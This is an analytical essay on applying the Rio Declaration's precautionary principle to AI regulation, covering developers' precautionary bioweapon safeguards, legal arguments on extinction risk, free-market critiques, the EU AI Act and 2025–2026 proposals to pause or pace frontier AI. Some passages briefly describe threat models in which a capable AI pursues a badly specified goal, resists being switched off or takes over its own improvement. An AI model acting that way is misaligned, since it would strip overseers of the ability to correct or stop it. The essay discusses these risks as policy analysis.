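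*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a statement of broad agreement among AI researchers, also recommends that policymakers establish reporting by leading developers to generate evidence. People who disagree about how dangerous AI is can therefore still agree on such measures.

### Two readings of "cost-effective"

Principle 15 covers only cost-effective measures, and writers on AI disagree about what that requires. Kaivanto reads "cost-effective" as a benefit-cost test, under which a government identifies the measures that the evidence justifies and adopts the one with the largest net benefit, or none if no measure has a positive net benefit. Kaivanto rejects the narrower, lowest-cost reading because comparing measures that way requires assuming that each additional unit of protection is worth the same amount, and worth the same to everyone. This objection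 is a reason to prefer a benefit-cost test, but it isn't evidence that "cost-effective" means one in Principle 15.

Druzin and colleagues, who argue that states have a legal duty to reduce the risk of extinction from AI, reply that cost-effectiveness "cannot be equated with cost-benefit analysis". They point to the climate convention, which links cost-effectiveness to securing global benefits "at the lowest possible cost". This wording is good evidence for the narrow reading, since the convention's clause otherwise closely follows Principle 15.

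Druzin and colleagues' other main authority, the European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000), supports them only in part. It sets out how the European Union intends to use precaution, and does not interpret the phrase in Principle 15. Under these guidelines, officials cannot reduce the examination of pros and cons to an economic cost-benefit analysis, and should give public health more weight than economic considerations. But the same passage also requires an economic analysis where appropriate and possible, and an overall advantage from any measure. The Commission therefore treats cost-benefit analysis as one input among several, giving it a smaller role than Kaivanto wants but a larger one than Druzin and colleagues suggest.

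The choice of reading matters most for AI, as it does for the solvent filter, when the harm itself is in dispute. Under a benefit-cost test, an opponent can defeat safeguards against AI-assisted bioweapons by proposing a lower probability of an attack. Under the narrow reading, the government can decide without an exact probability that widely available models should not give novices substantial help with such weapons, though it still has to defend that decision.

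### Safeguards before proof

Some AI companies have acted on incomplete evidence. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections against people seeking help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 Protections* states that the company had "not yet determined" whether the model needed them. The protections include automatic filters on questions and answers about such weapons, and more than 100 security controls, mainly to prevent theft of the model.

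Anthropic started preparing the protections before it had a model that required them. According to *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need them, but the company expected an increasing risk that later models would. Principle 15 allows this kind of early preparation because it covers threats of damage as well as observed damage. The company also had more than a bare suspicion to act on, because its models had improved steadily from one to the next.

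OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, a system that can carry out tasks online. OpenAI's threshold for stronger safeguards was that a system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. The *ChatGPT agent system card* says the company lacked "definitive evidence" that the agent could do this but applied the safeguards anyway as a "precautionary approach". Fortune (2025) reported that they included refusing prompts that might be used to make a bioweapon and flagging suspicious requests for expert review. *GPT-5*, the documentation for OpenAI's next major model, gives the same reason for treating that model the same way.

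Both decisions closely resemble the central rule of Principle 15. A biological attack could do serious and irreversible damage, and neither company used the lack of proof as a reason to postpone protection. The decisions are less close to the principle's requirement that measures be cost-effective. Anthropic reports that its filters need only moderate extra computing power and occasionally block legitimate questions, which is a small burden compared with withholding the model. But neither company published a comparison of costs and benefits, or showed that it had chosen the cheapest adequate safeguards. Each set a danger level in advance and tied protections to it, which is nearer to the narrow reading of "cost-effective" than to Kaivanto's. Principle 15 also did not apply to either decision, because it is addressed to states and concerns the environment.

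Anthropic's policy is stricter than Principle 15 in one respect. It requires the stronger protections when a model reaches the danger threshold, and also when the company has not determined that the model is sufficiently far below it. The burden of proof therefore falls on whoever wants weaker protection, as in the version of the strong principle that Sachs defends. The difference is that Anthropic wrote the standard and judges whether its own model meets it. The company may remove the protections if further tests show that the model is below the threshold, which fits the European Commission's advice to review precautionary measures as the science develops.

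Bengio and colleagues report that several developers added safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that their models would help novices make such weapons. Taken literally, that is a very low standard of evidence, since nobody can rule out every danger. The standard is easiest to defend for measures like these safeguards, which leave the product on sale and do little harm if the alarm is false. Banning the same models over a false alarm would do much more harm, so a government would need either stronger evidence or a much larger danger to justify a ban.

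## How the principle is used for and against regulating AI

The fullest legal argument from Principle 15 concerns human extinction, the largest danger anyone attributes to AI. Druzin and colleagues, three law professors in Hong Kong, argue that this risk already obliges states to regulate AI under international law. Opponents of regulation answer that precaution would deprive the world of most of AI's benefits. They are usually objecting to a strong precautionary principle, and some of their objections do not apply to Principle 15.

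### A legal duty to prevent extinction

The argument for regulating AI starts from the fear of many leading AI experts that the technology could destroy humanity, which is a threat of serious or irreversible damage. Other experts disagree, but under Principle 15 a lack of certainty is no excuse for delay. Precaution now applies well beyond the environment, so it can cover AI. Precaution alone might only permit states to regulate the risk, but on this argument their duty to protect the right to life obliges them to do so.

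Extinction would clearly be serious and irreversible, but it is an open question whether expert alarm shows that there is a threat. Druzin and colleagues treat the level of alarm as enough, but their survey evidence is weaker than it looks. The 2022 survey of AI researchers measured whether respondents thought a catastrophe as bad as nuclear war was plausible, not how likely they thought it was. They also write that these same respondents put the odds of extinction at 10 per cent or higher, but that figure comes from a separate survey. Druzin and colleagues offer better evidence when they describe how a capable system could pursue a badly specified goal and people could find that they cannot switch it off. Other people can examine and test a mechanism like that, so it is closer than a count of worried experts to the "plausible indications" that the seabed judges asked for.

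The step about disagreement stays closest to the text of Principle 15. The article supports it by quoting Vanuatu's ambassador, who told climate negotiators in 1991 that small islands could not wait for conclusive proof: "The proof, we fear, will kill us." The comparison is only partly apt, because scientists in 1991 disagreed about how much warming people were causing but had measured the rise in carbon dioxide and knew how it trapped heat. Druzin and colleagues themselves put extinction by AI in a different category, where scientists disagree about whether the threat exists. Principle 15 does not exclude such cases, but it sets no minimum level of evidence, and this omission matters most for them. The step also removes an objection to acting without giving a reason to act.

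To extend precaution beyond the environment, the article cites its use in treaties on chemicals and biotechnology, in trade rules on food safety and in European health law. It also argues that precaution was always about people, since Principle 1 of the Rio Declaration puts human beings "at the centre of concerns" for sustainable development. Principle 1 explains why states wanted to protect the environment, but it does not make a clause about environmental degradation apply to software. The article's own footnotes cite contrary authorities. The legal scholar Arie Trouwborst wrote in 2007 that the principle's reach in general international law "is restricted to the environment", and in 1998 the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body found that the principle still lacked an authoritative formulation outside environmental law. The later climate rulings did not fill this gap, so the case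 for applying precaution beyond the environment remains an argument for extending the law.

The right to life is meant to make up for this, because it binds states whatever the threat. The Human Rights Committee, which monitors the main UN treaty on civil and political rights, requires states to respond to "reasonably foreseeable" threats to life, including threats that never kill anyone. But the Committee explicitly endorsed precaution only for environmental degradation, climate change and unsustainable development, and the decided cases are less helpful than the article suggests. The article cites a complaint by Torres Strait islanders against Australia, in which the Committee considered dangers from rising seas 10 to 15 years away. The Committee rejected the right-to-life part, partly because Australia still had time to act. The article also cites European judgments about a rubbish tip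 and a reservoir as examples of threats that had yet to materialise, but a methane explosion at the tip had already killed 39 people, two years after an expert report warned of the danger.

These cases support a duty to deal with a known danger before it kills people. A court would have to go much further to find a duty to deal with a danger whose existence experts dispute. A court might do so, since the Committee reads the right to life broadly, but none has yet done it for AI.

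Even if the argument succeeded, the duty would be fairly modest. According to the article, a state would have to keep assessing the risk and set up a legal framework for licensing, supervising and securing the activity, with some freedom to choose how. Human rights law does not bind companies directly, so the duty would reach private laboratories through the states that regulate them. It would also cover harm abroad, which matters a great deal for AI because a handful of countries host the leading developers and everyone else would share the consequences of a disaster.

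### From weak precaution to strong

Druzin and colleagues rely on a weak precautionary principle up to this point, then turn to the burden of proof. They acknowledge that reversing it has "not yet received sufficient international support", but call it "logical" to place the burden on AI developers. They conclude that states should not authorise AI products until their potential adverse effects, including any threat to human existence, are "fully understood".

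Requiring developers to fully understand a model before releasing it applies the standard of the World Charter for Nature, not of Principle 15. It would keep every current general-purpose model off the market, since nobody fully understands any of them. The standards in the sources cited for it are much weaker. The Council of Europe's explanatory report on its AI treaty observes that some developers cannot proceed unless they are "reasonably sure" of avoiding harmful effects. California's bill SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers of the largest models to assess whether they could cause critical harm and to take "reasonable care" to prevent it, which a developer can do without fully understanding a model.

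The article's best reason for shifting the burden comes from Judge Weeramantry's dissent in the 1995 *Nuclear Tests* litigation, in which New Zealand tried to reopen its case against France. He argued that the party creating a danger may hold most of the information about it. This is also true of AI companies, and it is a strong reason to make them disclose what they know and test for what they don't, but disclosure falls well short of full understanding. The proposed rule may also apply too late. If the danger is that people lose control of a very capable system, that could happen in the developer's data centre, months before anyone asks permission to sell it.

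The article also considers the more cautious reading, that precaution permits a government to act. Suppose a country banned an imported AI product as too dangerous, and the exporting country complained under trade law. In a 2001 dispute over asbestos, the Appellate Body held that a government setting health policy may rely in good faith on a "divergent, but qualified and respected" scientific opinion. The government that banned the AI product would not need to show that most experts agreed with it. This is a much smaller claim than a duty to prevent extinction, and much easier to defend.

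### The case for innovation

The best-known attack on precaution in AI policy is *Ten Ways the Precautionary Principle Undermines Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), by Daniel Castro and Michael McLaughlin of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank. They define the precautionary principle as a rule that lets governments restrict a technology until those proposing it prove it will not harm the public. They prefer the innovation principle. Their version says governments should generally encourage innovation, because most innovations benefit society and pose "modest and not irreversible risks". They think regulators should step in case by case, where markets, courts and existing laws are not enough and the potential harm is more than minor.

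Castro and McLaughlin's strongest argument is that caution can do harm. They point out that European restrictions on genetically modified crops reduced the incomes of small farmers in Africa, and cite research suggesting that such crops could have saved thousands of lives in African countries that delayed approving them. The paralysis objection depends on missed benefits like these.

Their examples from AI are more mixed. In 2016, Chicago lawmakers proposed an ordinance against self-driving cars, calling them a "job killer". In 2017, a taxi industry group asked New York to ban them for 50 years. San Francisco charged over $1,400 for a 180-day permit, extendable once, to run one delivery robot. These may well be bad policies, but they were mostly about jobs and crowded pavements. They were not a response to scientific uncertainty about serious or irreversible harm, so neither form of the precautionary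 principle would justify them.

As a general outlook, the innovation principle is compatible with Principle 15. A technology that poses only modest and reversible risks does not meet Principle 15's trigger, and ITIF concedes that precaution makes sense for nuclear power, because a mistake there can be catastrophic. The conflict comes from ITIF's practical advice to wait and craft solutions for specific problems "if they occur", which is too late if the harm is irreversible. The disagreement is therefore partly a factual one about whether AI resembles nuclear power. Castro and McLaughlin call Elon Musk "completely wrong" about the danger, and quote a robotics executive who compared the chance of a scientist building a hostile superintelligence to that of accidentally building a space station from Lego. That confident statement was about systems far less capable than today's, so it is weak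 evidence now.

The law professor John McGinnis makes a narrower argument. In a 2022 chapter that Druzin and colleagues quote, McGinnis finds an "overwhelming case" against regulating AI for existential risk at present. McGinnis argues that AI's benefits are certain and substantial, that there is no consensus that the risk exists, and that regulators should wait until they know more. Part of this argument is directed at strong precaution, which McGinnis criticises for discounting the benefits that regulation prevents. But Principle 15 rules out using a lack of expert agreement as a reason to wait, at least in environmental protection.

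McGinnis could avoid the conflict by resting the argument on cost-effectiveness, which Principle 15 allows. If the danger is remote and knowledge is improving, early rules may be badly designed, and waiting may lose little. The argument would then depend on the danger being remote, which was easier to believe in 2022. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically" faster since about that summer. Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, so he is not a neutral source, though here his claim supports slowing the company's own product. McGinnis also weighs the risk against all the benefits of AI, but a regulator should count only the benefits that a particular rule would sacrifice, which would be very few for a duty to report accidents.

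*The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024), published by the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that current AI rules grew out of frameworks for older "big data" systems, and that these frameworks do not suit large language models, which come from a different computing paradigm. It recommends case-based rules for specific applications instead of general ones. Its definition of the precautionary principle starts with the trigger of Principle 15, serious or irreversible damage, but adds a requirement that Principle 15 does not contain, that caution "necessitates strictly regulating the technology's release".

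The practical point holds even though the definition is loose, because a government may always reject a measure that does not work. Kaivanto's doubts about sandboxes for general-purpose models support the same conclusion. But regulating by application also leaves a gap. When a hospital uses a language model to summarise patients' notes, a regulator can identify the application and its operator. Someone who asks the same model for help with a pathogen is not using any application that a regulator could have listed in advance, so safeguards against that use have to apply to the model.

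Several critics of AI regulation rely on Cass Sunstein, whose attack on strong precaution McGinnis cites. Druzin and colleagues reply that Sunstein's own principle for catastrophic harm supports "a large margin of safety". The reply is fair, and it means critics can't cite Sunstein against all precaution about extinction. But Sunstein's principle doesn't commit him to any particular AI rule, and his earlier limit on very costly precautions could rule out a long halt to AI development.

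### What laws and official guidance contain

Both sides describe official texts as more precautionary, or more hostile to precaution, than they are. ITIF, for example, quotes the European Parliament's 2017 resolution on robotics as saying that research and commercialisation should be "conducted in accordance with the precautionary principle", but leaves out the rest of the sentence, which calls for precautions proportional to the level of protection, "while encouraging progress". The text names the principle, but in a weak form that already includes much of what ITIF wants. The sentence comes from a voluntary code of conduct for robotics engineers attached to the resolution, and the resolution itself was a request to the European Commission that did not bind engineers.

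The articles of the European Union's AI Act of 2024 do not mention the precautionary principle. They ban some uses of AI outright and grade the remaining duties by risk. AEI traces this approach to the principle's place in the EU treaties. That is plausible, but it is an inference, since grading by risk is common in product safety law and can be explained without the principle.

The Act is sometimes stricter in substance than Principle 15. The provider of a high-risk system, such as software for sorting job applicants, must show that it meets the Act's requirements before putting it on the market. This places the burden of proof on the promoter, as does the version of the principle that Sachs defends. The provider often checks its own compliance, however, which lightens the burden. Druzin and colleagues criticize the Act for not directly addressing extinction, but it comes close. Developers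 of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and the preamble lists unintended problems of control among them.

Brazil's AI bill, number 2338 of 2023, refers to the principle explicitly. As introduced, it applied precaution to systems whose effects might be irreversible or hard to reverse, and required their impact assessments to consider even early, incomplete or speculative evidence. That is a lower standard of evidence than the seabed judges' plausible indications. But the clause is weak in the sense used for Principle 15, because it governs only what an assessment must consider and would not require a developer to disprove every speculation before releasing a product. The Brazilian Senate passed an amended bill in December 2024 and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies.

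The United States took the opposite position in November 2020, when the White House budget office issued memorandum M-21-06. The office told federal agencies to avoid a precautionary approach that holds AI to an "impossibly high standard" and so denies society its benefits. Blackwelder's demand for proof that damage will not occur is such a standard, but Principle 15 does not require that proof. An agency could follow both the memorandum and Principle 15 by adopting low-cost safeguards against a serious but unproven danger. The office also told agencies to compare AI with the systems it would replace. This is sensible for self-driving cars, because human drivers kill people every day, but less useful for a model with abilities that no earlier system had.

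### Proposals to prohibit or slow AI

In 2025 and 2026, the disputes moved from particular products to the pace of AI development itself. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from technology, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported that Steve Bannon also signed. The institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* would keep the prohibition in place until there was "broad scientific consensus" that developers could proceed safely and controllably, and strong public support.

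The statement's wording is strongly precautionary, although it does not mention the precautionary principle. Development stops by default, and those who want to resume it have to satisfy the conditions. The statement is milder than Blackwelder's formula, because a broad consensus can tolerate some dissent and some remaining risk. It also leaves existing AI tools alone, which makes it much narrower than the market rule that Druzin and colleagues propose. The condition about public support would let the public refuse a superintelligence that every scientist considered safe, so it rests on a claim about democracy rather than on scientific uncertainty, and that claim needs its own defence. The harder practical problem is how scientists would reach a consensus about a system that nobody may build. They would have to rely on theory and on experiments with weaker systems, and might never agree that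 the results applied to superintelligence.

On 16 November 2026, two groups that advise the European Commission, one on science and one on ethics, issued a joint statement. The abstract of the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence* recommends that lower-risk applications move faster, while high-risk, highly autonomous or "difficult-to-reverse" deployments get stronger testing, human oversight and safeguards. The concern with reversibility recalls the trigger of Principle 15, and matching safeguards to risk is a weak form of precaution. The advisers also want safety and security to remain "absolute prerequisites" for developing and deploying AI. Taken literally, this stronger demand would stop any system whose safety was in doubt. The advisers probably meant it less strictly, since the same abstract recommends a "proportionate, risk-based approach".

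Later that month, Amodei set out a plan for American legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The plan proposed mandatory risk assessments, testing and audits; independent evaluators working inside AI companies; a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement; and measures to pace the most advanced models. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026), a digest of an Axios report, the plan includes a 60-to-90-day wait before a company uses a new model to develop the next one. The government might also have the power to block training or releases.

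Most of this is weak precaution. The assessments and evaluators produce information, and the wait ends after a fixed time whether or not anyone has proved the model safe. The blocking power would be weak if officials had to show a serious danger before using it, as under the American chemicals law of 1976, which achieved little. It would be strong if companies had to show safety first, as in drug approval. AIAIAI.FYI reports that OpenAI's leaders, speaking on the same day, wanted laboratories to prove their safety measures before building smarter systems. As worded, that is a strong principle, but its effect would depend on who judged the proof.

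Amodei rejects a halt as "both infeasible and undesirable", arguing that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great and that developers can build it safely. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. The Future of Life Institute's signatories want nobody to build powerful AI until scientists believe it is safe. When the evidence is inconclusive, Amodei's rule lets development continue, while theirs forbids it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that careful work at the companies will be enough. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with Amodei that states should be free to pass stricter laws and that following the rules should not shield a company from liability, but calls even Anthropic's best safety standards "woefully inadequate".

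Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, described the plan's reception outside Anthropic as chilly. The White House adviser David Sacks called the plan regulatory capture, meaning that established companies would use the rules to keep out competitors. This objection does not depend on how uncertain the science is, so neither a weak nor a strong principle answers it. It should affect the design of the rules, because protecting incumbents costs the public something, and a cost-effective measure would keep that cost low. Inspectors and audits are a bigger burden for a small company than for Anthropic, which is a reason to apply them only to developers of the most capable models. Sacks's charge is a reason to look closely at who writes the rules and who can afford to follow them, but it is not evidence about whether the danger is real.
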